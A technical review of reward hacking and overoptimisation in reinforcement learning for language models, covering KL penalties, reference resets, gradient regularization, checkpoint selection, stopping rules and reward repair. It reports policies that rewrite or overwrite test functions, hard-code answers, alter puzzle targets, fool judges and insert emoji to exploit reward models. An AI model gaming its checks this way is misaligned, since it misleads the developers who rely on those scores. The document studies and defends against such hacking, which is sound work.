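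The guarantee requires that the proxy and true reward be positively correlated and have finite variances, and that the policy never produce a response that the reference policy could not. It covers heavy-tailed errors with finite variance. If the correlation ρ is 0.8 and the proxy has risen by 1.5 standard deviations, true reward has risen by at least 0.375 standard deviations when the χ² divergence is 4, but may have fallen by as much as 0.375 when it is 9.

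Long training runs soon leave the range where this guarantee is useful. Chi-squared divergence (χ²) is always at least e^KL − 1, so in this example the theorem stops guaranteeing a gain by the time KL reaches about 2 nats. Of Stiennon and colleagues' two final policies, the one that drifted less had a KL of 14 nats. At that distance, χ² is at least 1.2 million, and the proxy would have to rise by more than 600 standard deviations before the formula guaranteed any gain. A chi-squared penalty could still work better than a KL penalty in practice, but the theorem can't explain why at such distances.

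Tang and colleagues use the same divergence to relate a reward model's error on its training data to its error on the policy's outputs. With rewards between 0 and 1, their bound is

difference between average proxy and true reward ≤ √(1 + χ²) · (root-mean-square error on the training data).

The rare hack shows how large this amplification can be. If the hack makes up 0.1% of the training data, and the reward model is exactly right except that it scores the hack 1 instead of 0, its root-mean-square error on that data is only 0.032. At β = 0.2, the average overstatement is 0.129 and the bound is 0.132. At β = 0.1, both are about 0.96, roughly thirty times the root-mean-square error. The bound is nearly exact in this case, and at β = 0.1 the reward is worthless even though the validation error was negligible.

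Tang and colleagues separate the effect of new prompts from the effect of a changed policy. A KL penalty can reduce only the second effect. If the reward model was trained on one kind of prompt and the run uses another, the proxy may be wrong even before the policy changes.

### Penalties added at the peak

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, tested whether adding a KL penalty when quality peaks can keep it there. They used mathematics problems, where a checker rewards correct final answers. They first trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that has no KL penalty, and found the checkpoint just before accuracy on AIME24, a set of competition problems, began to fall. They then resumed training from that checkpoint with a KL penalty, using the checkpoint as the reference policy and a different β in each run.

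A KL penalty with a coefficient β of 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1 delayed the collapse in accuracy but did not prevent it. At a β of 1.0, accuracy held steady but stopped improving. A second way of estimating the KL gave the same results. Penalising distance from the original base model instead made performance deteriorate rapidly.

Huang and colleagues attribute the collapse to the direction in which the penalty measures KL. It strongly penalises responses that are unlikely under the reference policy, but only weakly penalises abandoning responses that the reference policy would have given. Suppose the reference policy uses ten methods of solution equally often. A policy that always uses one of them has a KL of log 10, or 2.3 nats, which is the maximum for any policy that uses only these ten methods. The reverse KL, KL(π₀ ‖ π), grows without limit as the probabilities of the other nine approach zero.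 When Huang and colleagues measured both directions after 100 steps, a larger β had greatly reduced the penalised KL but had reduced the reverse KL much less.

Their method, ARMOR, adds to each group of rollouts one correct answer sampled from the reference policy. It also computes the update as if all the rollouts came from a mixture of the current policy and the reference policy. The added answers alone kept accuracy stable, while with the mixture alone accuracy peaked higher and then collapsed. With both, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's AIME24 accuracy rose from 37.1% at the earlier peak to 43.0% after 200 more steps. The researchers chose checkpoints by AIME24 score, so the rise from 15.2% to 18.1% on AIME25 is a fairer estimate of the gain. Sampling the extra answers increased the computation needed for generation by about a quarter.

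These runs are evidence about overfitting more than about reward hacking. Training and validation both rewarded a correct final answer, so the gap was between performance on training problems and performance on new ones. ARMOR also relies on the checker to confirm that each added answer is correct. If the reference policy already hacks a flawed checker, some of the added answers will be hacks, and ARMOR will help preserve them.

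### Resetting the reference policy

Some recipes periodically replace the reference policy with the current one, so the penalty restrains only recent change. In theory, this is the same as using a weaker penalty. Each round multiplies the probability of a response by exp(r/β), so k rounds multiply it by exp(k·r/β), as a single round with coefficient β/k would. With β at 0.2, the probability of the rare hack is 13% after one round and 96% after a reset and a second round, the same as if β had been 0.1 from the start.

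Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that keeping the reference policy fixed and resetting it periodically give different results in practice. They trained policies to summarise Reddit posts, using an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold measure and a proxy trained on its labels. One comparison set β to 0.06 with a fixed reference policy and to 0.3 with a reset every 200 steps. In theory, these settings are equivalent after five rounds. Around that point the proxy rewards were similar, but gold reward was clearly higher with resets.

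| Policy | Win rate before reinforcement learning | After GRPO with a fixed reference policy | After GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

The win rates are against reference summaries, with the gold model as judge. For the smaller Pythia model, no fixed β worked as well as resets. Reducing β each round, to β/2 in the second, β/3 in the third and so on, worked better than keeping it constant but not as well as resets.

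The equivalence concerns only the final optimum, so Ackermann and colleagues look for the difference in the path training takes. At the start of each round, proxy reward rises quickly and the gradient is large. Once reward levels off, the gradient shrinks and the policy settles in what they call a flat region, where small changes to its parameters hardly affect proxy reward. In a run with the smaller Pythia model, the proxy's error on the policy's own outputs shrank along with the gradient, so each new round began with a more accurate proxy.

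If this account is right, long rounds should work better, because the error falls mainly after reward has stopped rising. Longer rounds did give more gold reward for a given KL, but rounds of 400 steps took too many resources for routine use. Resetting the reference every few steps is unlikely to give the same benefit.

### Penalising large gradients

If flat regions explain the improvement, training can target them directly. Gradient regularization does this by subtracting a multiple of the gradient's squared length from the objective. Ackermann and colleagues estimate its effect by computing the usual gradient, moving the parameters a tiny distance along it, and computing the gradient again on the same responses. They use the difference between the two gradients to adjust the update. In one setup, this lengthened the policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the responses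 took 7.4 seconds.

They compared the methods on general instructions (AlpacaFarm), with a learned reward model as the proxy, and on school mathematics (GSM8K), with either an answer checker or a small language-model judge. The AlpacaFarm figures are win rates, and the GSM8K figures are the share of problems solved.

| Task and proxy | Parameters | Before | No penalty | KL penalty | Resets | Gradient regularization |
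|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 17.4% | 18.5% |
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 27.1% | 29.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GSM8K, answer checker | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | – | 56.2% |
| GSM8K, answer checker | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | – | 75.7% |
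| GSM8K, judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | – | 41.0% |
| GSM8K, judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | – | 67.8% |

Gradient regularization did best in every row, but some of its lead may come from tuning. For GSM8K, the researchers reused β from their earlier experiments without adjusting it, and they tried a second learning rate for gradient regularization and the unpenalised runs but not for the KL penalty. Results also varied widely between runs. When they repeated the whole AlpacaFarm pipeline three times with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, including reward model training, the KL penalty's win rate ranged from 25.1% to 38.5%. On the repeat with the most accurate reward model, resets had a higher win rate than gradient regularization (42.4% versus 40.2%).

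The theory behind gradient regularization assumes continuous actions and a true reward that changes smoothly, and neither assumption fits text well. The method also does not protect against a proxy that is wrong over a wide, flat region. A verifier that accepts any program with a rigged test function might be such a proxy, since many variants of the hack would earn the same full reward. Ackermann and colleagues did not see this in their experiments, but they warn that gradient regularization could even cause hacking in such cases. In their judge runs without a penalty, the gradient grew as hacking began, so its length is worth logging, but a hack in a flat region would not increase it.

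### Keeping the penalty or dropping it

The GSM8K results show why practice varies. With an answer checker as the reward, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's score by about eight points and did not help the larger one. With a judge that the policy could fool, the larger model scored 1.9% without the penalty and 55.5% with it. The larger model, the problems and the penalty were the same in both cases, so the value of the penalty depended on how easily the policy could exploit the reward.

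Several large reasoning runs have dropped the KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues list GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3, two open models from 2025, and Huang and colleagues list the DAPO recipe. The argument for dropping it is that a checker's results stay reliable however far the policy moves, so there is no reason to keep the policy near a starting model that reasons poorly. Dropping the penalty also avoids running the reference model on every response.

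The argument for dropping the KL penalty when the reward is verifiable depends on the checker staying reliable. The coding policies that learned to rewrite their tests were also checked by a program, and its verdicts became less reliable as the policies changed. Before dropping the penalty for this reason, a team should establish that the policy cannot influence the verification.

Other developers keep a KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues cite Kimi K2, whose developers kept it to stabilize training, and Huang and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 used a β of 0.001. With that β and a reward difference of 1, the solution formula would allow the odds of a hack to grow by a factor of e¹⁰⁰⁰. A coefficient this small may steady the updates, but it cannot stop a hack that appears in sampling from eventually dominating the model's outputs.

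Runs without a penalty can gain a good deal of true reward before it declines. Wang and colleagues, whose inequality appears above, trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model against one reward model and measured gold reward with a separate, larger one. Over five seeds, gold reward peaked at 1.20 above the starting policy with PPO, at a KL divergence of 27 nats, and at 1.27 above it with GRPO, at 39 nats. A penalty strict enough to hold these policies within a few nats would probably have prevented much of that gain. Because the two algorithms peaked at different distances, a KL budget chosen for one may not suit the other.

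The evidence favours starting with a KL penalty if the proxy is a reward model or a judge, and without one if it is a secure, exact checker. When a penalty is used, it also favours checking whether a weaker one gives more gold reward. With either kind of proxy, if the policy can find and exploit a common hack, the reward has to be improved, because any penalty strong enough to suppress the hack also suppresses legitimate solutions that are no more common than the hack.

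### Choosing beta by gold reward

A team can choose β with a set of short runs, scored by a gold measure that plays no part in training.

1. Fix the scale of the reward before comparing any values of β, including whether the algorithm divides by the spread within each group. If rewards later double, β has to double too.

2. Sample the reference policy and count known hacks. To keep a hack that starts at a share p below a share s, the solution formula requires β to be at least D / log[ s(1 − p) / (p(1 − s)) ], where D is the hack's reward advantage. For a hack that starts at 0.1%, with an advantage of 1 and a limit of 5%, this gives about 0.25. The same β would hold an honest solution of equal rarity and reward to about 5%. If the task depends on such solutions, no β is suitable and the team should repair the reward instead.

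3. Train short runs with β at zero and at several values, each about three times the last. Then search more finely around the best one. Ackermann and colleagues searched from 0.03 to 0.15 with a fixed reference policy and from 0.2 to 0.5 with resets, but these ranges apply to their reward scales.

4. Score saved checkpoints from every run on the same held-out prompts, and plot gold reward against both training steps and KL. If the runs share one curve against KL, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty is doing the work of early stopping, and a weak penalty with careful checkpoint selection should do as well. If a penalised run has higher gold reward at the same KL, the penalty is adding something that stopping early would not.

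5. Continue the run with β at zero until its gold reward has clearly peaked. If every run ends before the decline begins, the comparison will favour the weakest penalty, because its costs have not yet appeared.

6. Repeat the best two or three settings with different random seeds, and score the winner on prompts that played no part in the choice. Deng and colleagues found large differences in onset between runs of the same recipe, so one good run at a given β may be luck.

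7. Keep measuring gold reward during the full run. In CHERRL, self-praise took hold only after more than 450 steps, and a 200-step search would have missed it at any β. A change of policy model, algorithm, reward or reference policy calls for a new search.

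## When to stop and which checkpoint to keep

If a run saves checkpoints, a team can train past the peak of true reward, confirm that gold reward has fallen, and go back to a checkpoint from near the peak. The team uses the same noisy gold scores to decide when to stop training and which checkpoint to keep. Choosing the checkpoint is easier to get wrong, because the highest score usually overestimates how good that checkpoint is.

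### A procedure

The team should write down its rules for stopping and for choosing a checkpoint before the run starts. Once people have seen the curves, they can usually find an interval, a smoothing method or a benchmark that favours the checkpoint they already like.

1. Fix the gold measure, the prompts and the sampling settings. Set some of the gold prompts aside for a final check, and score no checkpoint on them until the choice is made.

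2. Set the evaluation interval by how quickly a run can go wrong. In Beigi and colleagues' main run, sustained hacking began about 60 steps after gold reward peaked, so evaluating every 100 steps would have shown little of the turn. Save checkpoints at least as often as you evaluate, because extra ones near the peak can be scored later.

3. Smooth the gold scores by averaging each one with the scores just before and after it. This reduces the standard error by a factor of √3 at best and delays the result by one evaluation.

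4. Stop when the smoothed score has been more than two standard errors below its best value at two evaluations in a row. Neighbouring smoothed scores share two of their three evaluations, so a cautious team may wait for a third.

5. Keep the earliest checkpoint whose smoothed score is within one standard error of the best.

6. Compare that checkpoint with the starting policy on the reserved prompts, and read a sample of its transcripts. Include answers that both the proxy and the gold measure score highly, since a hack that fools both will be among them.

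The following invented coding run shows how the rules apply. The team tests the model on 450 problems every 50 steps. The paired standard error between two checkpoints is 1.5 points, as in the earlier example, and about 0.9 after smoothing.

| Step | Proxy pass rate | Gold pass rate | Smoothed gold | Hack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 55% | 40% | – | 0% |
| 100 | 63% | 47% | 45.0% | 0% |
| 150 | 68% | 48% | 47.3% | 0% |
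| 200 | 71% | 47% | 48.0% | 1% |
| 250 | 74% | 49% | 47.7% | 2% |
| 300 | 78% | 47% | 46.3% | 4% |
| 350 | 82% | 43% | 43.3% | 9% |
| 400 | 85% | 40% | 40.3% | 18% |
| 450 | 87% | 38% | – | 30% |

The best smoothed score is 48.0%, so the stopping line is 46.2%. The scores for steps 350 and 400 fall below it, which the team learns after evaluating step 450. It then stops training and keeps the checkpoint from step 150, the earliest to score above 47.1%.

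Step 250 scored highest, but 2% of solutions were already hacks by then. It beat step 150 by one point, which is less than the standard error. When two checkpoints score about the same, the earlier one is safer because it has moved less far from the reference policy and has had less time to learn the proxy's flaws.

Waiting for the decline cost 300 steps of compute in this example but no quality, because the earlier checkpoints were still on disk.

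### Signals for stopping

Frequent gold scoring can be expensive, so teams also use cheaper signals. One is a KL budget, which stops the run when the policy reaches a set distance from the reference policy. KL is easy to log, but setting the budget requires an earlier run with gold scores. If gold reward follows Gao and colleagues' fitted law, stopping at a quarter of the KL where it peaks loses less than half as much reward as stopping at four times that KL, so it is better to set the budget too low than too high. But the law describes smooth declines, and a budget doesn't protect against a hack that spreads before the policy reaches the limit. Budgets also transfer poorly between policies and algorithms.

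A plateau in proxy reward can be detected without extra measurement, and Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RAFT*, recommended using it as a signal to stop early. In their method, the policy repeatedly writes several responses to each prompt and trains on the one the reward model scores highest. They ran this method and PPO against proxies with 124 million and 1.3 billion parameters, using a 3-billion-parameter reward model as the gold measure. Gold reward rose and then fell, and overoptimization was worse with the smaller proxy. The fall typically came when proxy reward had levelled off or was rising much more slowly.

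A plateau in proxy reward fails as a stopping signal when the proxy is still climbing as gold reward falls, which Dong and colleagues also observed. A plateau means the policy has few ways left to raise the proxy. True reward peaks when the remaining ways start to lower quality more than they raise it, and this can happen much earlier. In the invented length example, proxy reward rises at the same rate before and after true reward peaks. In the coding example above, proxy reward gains 13 points between steps 250 and 450 while gold reward loses 11, so a team waiting for a plateau would have trained through the whole decline.

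A plateau can also come too early, when the policy is stuck on hard problems but has not started to hack. Stopping then gives up real progress that the policy might still make, so it is better to score gold reward at a plateau before deciding whether to stop.

The hack rate is a more precise signal than gold reward because it usually starts near zero. If it rises from 0% to 3% on 450 problems, the number of hacks has gone from zero to 13 or 14, which is hard to explain by chance. A 3-point fall in gold reward on the same problems is only two standard errors, even in a paired comparison.

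A team that wants to stop in time needs a much lower threshold than the 25% that Beigi and colleagues used to date onset. In the coding example, a 3% threshold gives a warning at step 300, while a 25% threshold gives none until step 450. The signal also requires someone to label the hacks, and it misses declines that involve no hacks, such as the first part of the one in Beigi and colleagues' run.

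The team should end a run when gold reward declines, because gold reward is the only one of these signals that measures the quality they care about. A low hack-rate threshold is worth adding as a second trigger for stopping, and a KL budget can limit the damage if gold evaluations are rare.

### A stopping rule with a guarantee

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) derived a stopping rule that uses only proxy reward but accounts for the proxy's accuracy. They represent a policy as a list of how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. A reward function is then a direction in the space of these lists, and a policy earns more reward the further it moves in that direction.

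The angle between the proxy's direction and true reward's direction measures how wrong the proxy is. At 0°, the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. At any angle below 90°, a policy that moves straight along the proxy's direction also gains true reward.

Training cannot keep going straight, because an action cannot happen less often than never. When the policy reaches such a limit, it has to turn and follow a less direct route to higher proxy reward. Each turn reduces the proxy reward gained per unit of distance and makes it more likely that the new direction lowers true reward. The rule is to stop when

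gain in proxy reward / distance moved < sin θ × the highest possible rate of gain,

where θ is an upper bound on the angle between proxy and true reward.

To see where the sine comes from, suppose the policy moves at an angle φ to the proxy's direction. It then gains proxy reward at cos φ times the highest possible rate. True reward's direction may be up to θ further away, so true reward can start to fall once φ + θ passes 90°, which is when cos φ drops below sin θ.

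With θ at 10°, training can continue until the rate of gain falls to 17% of its maximum, which is close to a plateau. With θ at 30°, it has to stop at 50%, and with θ at 60°, at 87%. Waiting for a plateau is therefore reasonable with a very accurate proxy, but with a poor one, true reward may already be falling while the proxy is still rising at close to its maximum rate.

If the rate of gain decreases steadily during training, the rule picks the policy on the training path with the highest minimum true reward across all true rewards within angle θ of the proxy. If the rate does not decrease steadily, the rule may stop at a worse point but still prevents a decline in true reward. The guarantee fails if the real angle is larger than θ, and the loss can then be as great as with no stopping rule.

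The rule gives up a lot of reward for this protection. Karwowski and colleagues tested it in small simulated environments, such as grids, with randomly drawn rewards. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments without the rule and in none with it. In the other four-fifths, there was no decline to prevent. Stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment, and it lost less when the proxy was accurate.

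Nobody could apply the rule exactly to a language model, since the list would need an entry for every possible text. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the frequencies from samples, which they expect to be resource-intensive and noisy. They also suggest estimating θ with a costly measure of true reward, such as expert judgement. A team that can afford to use such a measure throughout the run can watch gold reward instead. The rule can still guide how early to stop. The less a team trusts its proxy, the sooner it should act on a slowdown.

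### Why the best checkpoint looks better than it is

Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good and their gold scores have independent errors with standard deviation σ. On average, the highest score will be 1.54σ above the true value. The excess is 1.16σ for five checkpoints and 2.25σ for fifty, so the bias grows slowly with more frequent evaluation. Using four times as many prompts halves both σ and the bias.

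In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) measured this bias in 75 training runs where models learned by imitating example answers, without reinforcement learning. They split each test set into random halves, picked the most accurate checkpoint on one half, and compared it with the run's final checkpoint on both. The chosen checkpoint scored 1.33 percentage points higher than the final one on the half used to choose it. On the other half, it scored only 0.05 points higher, with a 95% interval from −0.22 to 0.34, so nearly all of the apparent gain was luck.

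Choosing by accuracy on separate validation data did not clearly beat keeping the final checkpoint either. In 60 runs on mathematics, increasing the validation set from 32 examples to about 310 improved the chosen checkpoint's test accuracy by 0.32 points, but this only matched the final checkpoint. When Chang and colleagues chose by validation loss, which measures how well a model predicts reference answers rather than how often its own answers are correct, the chosen checkpoint was 0.76 points worse than the final one.

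These results are only weak evidence against checkpoint selection in a run that overoptimises. Within a typical run, the best and worst checkpoints were only 3.5 points apart, so even a perfect choice would have gained little. After a collapse like the one in Beigi and colleagues' main run, almost any choice based on gold reward would beat the last checkpoint. Selection helps most after a large decline, and a small drop from the best score may be noise.

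Chang and colleagues also tried a method that needs no reference answers. It finds the most common answer to each question across all checkpoints and keeps the checkpoint that matches these answers most often. This worked about as well as choosing by accuracy. The method would be risky in a long reinforcement learning run, because once most of the saved checkpoints hack the reward, the most common answer may be a product of that hacking.

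The simplest protection is to report a score that played no part in choosing the checkpoint. In *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit* (2026), the researchers scored the starting policy and five later checkpoints on 150 development items. Step 100 had the highest score on five measures, so they kept it, and they fixed this choice before running the 945 items used for the final result.

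### Four runs with falling held-out success

*Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (Normann, Happe and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for the selected and final checkpoints of four long reinforcement learning runs. The runs trained a 4-billion-parameter model on Linux privilege escalation, a security task in which a program verifies success. In each round of an attempt, the model responds once and its tool calls run. All four runs rewarded verified success, and three added a bonus for using fewer rounds, less running time or both.

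Each run lasted 1,000 steps. Every 100 steps, the researchers measured success in 100 attempts at scenarios held out from training. They ranked checkpoints by success within 20 rounds and broke ties by success within 60 rounds and by the score at step 1,000.

| Reward | Step selected | Success at that step | Success at step 1,000 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 200 | 88% | 83% | 5 |
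| Success and fewer rounds | 400 | 90% | 75% | 15 |
| Success and less running time | 300 | 90% | 87% | 3 |
| Success and both bonuses | 200 | 87% | 79% | 8 |

All the scores use the same 20-round limit, so a change in the limit does not explain the falls. However, the researchers chose the higher score because it was the best of the run's ten checkpoints, which tends to exaggerate the fall. At a success rate of 88%, the standard error for 100 attempts is 3.2 points. If all ten checkpoints were equally good, the best score would be about 5 points too high on average. The score at step 1,000 has no such bias, because that checkpoint was not chosen for its score. A run with no decline would therefore show an average fall of about 5 points. The bias is somewhat smaller if every checkpoint faced the same scenarios, because the ten scores then share some of their error.

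By this standard, the falls of 3 and 5 points are no evidence of a decline, and the fall of 8 points is weak evidence. The fall of 15 points is stronger evidence. Chance alone would produce one that large in roughly one run in a hundred, although it is less surprising as the largest of four. The average fall is 7.75 points, about 3 more than chance would explain. True success probably declined in at least one run, but by less than the table shows.

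Comparing the final checkpoints with the starting policy avoids the bias altogether. The starting policy succeeded in 76% of 300 attempts. The run with only the round bonus ended at 75%, so 1,000 steps of training had not improved its success rate. The run that rewarded shorter running time ended at 87%, which is 2.6 standard errors above the start.

Normann and colleagues attribute the falls mainly to overfitting, because success on the training scenarios stayed high. The policy had apparently learned habits that worked only on those scenarios, which can happen even when the verifier is correct. The researchers also suspect that the round bonus led the policy to optimise a proxy, since a low round count is only a stand-in for efficient work. Adding this bonus lowered final success by 8 points, both with and without the running-time bonus. The combined effect from the two comparisons is about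 two standard errors.

The researchers kept the checkpoint from step 300 of the run that rewarded shorter running time. The selected checkpoints scored between 87% and 90%, too close to separate with 100 attempts each, so the researchers used tie-breakers to choose. The more informative tie-breaker was the score at step 1,000, where this run was 12 points ahead of the run with the round bonus.

They then tested the chosen checkpoint on a benchmark they had not used for any earlier decision. It succeeded in 93.3% of 120 attempts, compared with 79.2% for the starting policy, which confirms that training helped. The comparison does not include the checkpoint from step 1,000, so it does not show how much keeping the one from step 300 helped.

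### What stopping leaves unsolved

Choosing a checkpoint by its gold score is a mild form of optimisation for that score. If the gold measure misses a hack that raises the score, a team is more likely to choose a checkpoint that uses the hack. For example, a team selecting checkpoints with Hu and colleagues' strict evaluator would have counted hard-coded answers as progress.

The problem is worse when the proxy is also used to choose the checkpoint. *PragReST* (2026) describes a run that saves a checkpoint after every GRPO step and keeps the one that scores highest on held-out examples. Because the judge that supplied the training reward also produces these scores, this method catches overfitting to the training examples but misses overoptimization of the judge.

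*Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) scores each checkpoint by the average training reward on the hardest samples from the preceding steps, meaning those on which the policy was least certain. This requires no separate evaluation, so finding a strong checkpoint takes little extra compute if the checker is exact. But the method could favour a policy that hacks a flawed checker, because a hack is most likely to be the only passing answer when the problem is hard.

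Reading transcripts can reveal errors that every score shares, and simple statistics can show where to look. In an early experiment by Dong and colleagues, the reward model wrongly favoured emoji and the "#" sign, and the policy soon put them at random places in its responses. The researchers noticed because the variety of words in the selected training samples dropped quickly, and they cleaned or deleted the affected samples.

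Even a checkpoint from the peak may already have learned about the proxy. In Beigi and colleagues' main run, the checkpoint with the highest gold reward had a low hack rate but could already recognise what the tests would accept. If the team trains such a checkpoint further against the same tests, hacking may return sooner than it appeared the first time.

Stopping can also give up later gains. A dip in gold reward may be temporary, for example when the policy is switching from one way of solving problems to another. The team should save the optimiser's state along with the policy at each checkpoint so that it can resume the run. If gold reward falls again after that, the team has lost only the extra compute.

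Early stopping also cannot raise a run's peak gold reward. In the worked example of Gao and colleagues' law, a somewhat better proxy doubled that peak, to a level no checkpoint trained on the weaker proxy could reach.

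## How to repair the reward and continue training

Once gold reward has clearly started to fall, a team can release an earlier checkpoint or repair the reward and keep training. Releasing the earlier checkpoint makes sense if it is already good enough, or if nobody can tell what the policy is exploiting. If the team can identify the fault, repair makes sense because training on a better reward can raise the peak gold reward.

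The team also has to decide which checkpoint to resume training from. Training has reinforced the hack most in the last checkpoint, which may retain little of the intended skill. A checkpoint from near the peak in true reward keeps most of the progress on the intended task, but it may already have learned the exploit, so hacking could return quickly if the repair is incomplete.

Going back to the starting policy takes the most compute and removes the most of the old reward's influence. It may still leave the hack in place if the hack came from earlier fine-tuning, as in Khalifa and colleagues' experiments. The team then has to repeat the fine-tuning on data filtered by a gold measure.

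### Retraining the reward model in rounds

A reward model becomes less reliable as training moves the policy's answers away from those in the reward model's preference data. The usual repair is to sample new pairs of answers from the current policy, label them, train a new reward model on the labels, and optimise the policy again. Developers call this iterated RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Resetting the reference policy, by contrast, leaves the reward model unchanged.

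Gao and colleagues used their fitted law to estimate what the extra rounds are worth. Suppose training covers a total distance d, the square root of KL, in k equal rounds with a new reward model for each. One round gains (d/k)(a − b·log(d/k)), so k rounds give

R = d(a − b·log d + b·log k).

This is b·d·log k more than a single round over the same distance. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.2, as in the worked example, a single round peaks at a distance of 7.4 with a gold reward of 1.48. Splitting that distance into four rounds adds 0.2 × 7.4 × log 4 ≈ 2.0, bringing the total to about 3.5. Each round then covers 3.4 nats, far short of the 55 nats at which gold reward would peak if that round continued.

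The estimate assumes that *a* and *b* stay the same across rounds and that the distances add up as the policy continues from one round to the next. Gao and colleagues tested neither assumption. They warn that the formula can hold only up to some number of rounds. The predicted gain grows without limit as *k* increases, because the fitted law is too steep near the starting policy. Retraining leaves *a* unchanged, so it does not recover the reward lost to selecting for noise.

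Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran the procedure for four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Their policy was a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, and their main proxies had 70 million parameters. A 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels and served as the gold measure. In each round, they added preferences on 1,000 instructions and trained the policy for 6,000 PPO steps. They repeated most settings with eight random seeds.

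Retraining the reward model on all the data so far, and restarting the policy from the same point each time, narrowed the proxy-gold gap with every round. At distances beyond about 200 nats, gold scores were negative for first-round policies but still positive for fourth-round ones. But the gains flattened after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

### What to keep between rounds

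Wolf and colleagues compared three ways of using the preference data. Pooling the data from all rounds worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Using only the newest data, or a fixed-size sample from all rounds, was less effective but still much better than a single round. Pooling makes each reward model slower to train than the last, but the added time is usually small compared with the time it takes to train the policy.

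The choice of starting policy mattered even more. Restarting each round from the original fine-tuned policy was the most robust option. Continuing from the previous round's policy was the worst. That policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Policies that used the same sampled data but restarted each time kept improving, so the damage came from the starting policy.

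A compromise is to start each round from a weighted average of the previous round's initial and final parameters. With this method, results improved steadily on average, but runs that had badly overoptimised did not recover.

These results cast some doubt on Gao and colleagues' estimate, which assumes that the policy continues from round to round. But the estimate describes short rounds that end well before the peak, whereas Wolf and colleagues trained for a fixed number of steps and let early rounds go past it. Continuing may work better if each round stops early. Until someone shows that it does, restarting from the original policy with pooled data is safer. The models were small and a reward model supplied the labels, so the number of useful rounds could differ with human labellers and larger policies.

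The new comparisons also have to pair hacked answers with honest ones. If a share f of the policy's answers are hacks, a randomly drawn pair contains one of each with probability 2f(1 − f), which is 50% when f is 50% but only about 2% when f is 99%. Labelling random pairs from a policy that almost always hacks would therefore teach the new reward model little about the difference between hacked and honest answers. A team can instead sample from a checkpoint where the hack is common but not universal, or pair hacked answers with honest ones from an earlier checkpoint.

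### Combining reward models

Researchers hoped that several reward models would be harder to exploit than one, and in 2023 Coste and colleagues proposed combining the models' scores conservatively, for example by taking the lowest. Suppose three models score a strange answer 1.0, 1.2 and 4.0, and an ordinary one 1.5, 1.6 and 1.4. The strange answer has the higher average (2.1 against 1.5), but the ordinary one has the higher minimum (1.4 against 1.0). Neither averaging nor taking the minimum helps if all three models overrate the strange answer.

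Later work supports a modest role for ensembles. Eisenstein and colleagues reported in 2024 that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. Wolf and colleagues combined the reward models from successive rounds and found that averaging their scores did not clearly improve on the newest model alone. Averaging the models' parameters, which avoids running several models at once, did about as well. With proxies of 160 million parameters, both the average and the minimum score improved substantially, and by the fourth round they came close to a reward model trained on pooled data. A team that has kept all its comparisons can get at least as much benefit by training one reward model on all of them.

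### Closing a loophole

When the reward comes from a program, the direct repair is to change the program so that the hack no longer passes. A partial fix can easily miss some hacks. In Khalifa and colleagues' number puzzles, locking the file that contains the check would have stopped nearly all of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's hacks but none of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's, because that model changed the target number instead.

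The researchers' gold measure avoids both hacks because it takes only the model's expression and evaluates it against the original puzzle. Graders for other coding tasks should also take as little as possible from the policy's files. Closing loopholes one by one is less reliable because the policy can switch to any that remain, as it did in Beigi and colleagues' experiments.

A team can test a repair on saved rollouts before resuming training. The repaired grader should reject known hacks and still accept honest solutions. Rollouts from the last checkpoint are the best source of hacks, while honest solutions are best taken from rollouts near the peak in true reward. Teams can easily neglect to test honest solutions, but if a stricter grader also rejects good work, honest solutions earn reward less often and training favours any hack that still works.

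With PPO, the network that predicts scores also needs retraining, because it has learned to predict the flawed ones.

### Penalising or discarding detected hacks

Sometimes a team can recognise a hack but cannot remove the opportunity for it, for instance when an agent needs internet access for legitimate work. The team can then run a detector on every rollout and either subtract reward from flagged rollouts (a penalty) or drop them from the update (screening). Screening neither reinforces nor discourages the flagged rollouts.

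Experiments with Qwen3-4B on LeetCode problems show how a penalty and screening differ. The model could overwrite the function that tested its code, and without a remedy it learned to hack 79% of test problems. With an exact detector, the hack rate was about 0% under a penalty and 0.9% under screening. Both models also solved more problems honestly than a model trained with no loophole, for reasons that are still unclear. Some hacking remained under screening because the model also overwrote the test function in correct solutions. The detector didn't count these as hacks, so overwriting kept becoming more common.

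Real detectors make mistakes, and the experiments covered three imperfect ones, with three training runs for each setting.

- An exact detector with 10% of its labels flipped let one penalised run turn to hacking, which brought the average hack rate to 15%.
- A small classifier that reads the model's activations was about 80% accurate during training. With a penalty, the hack rate was 0%, but with screening one of the three runs turned to hacking.
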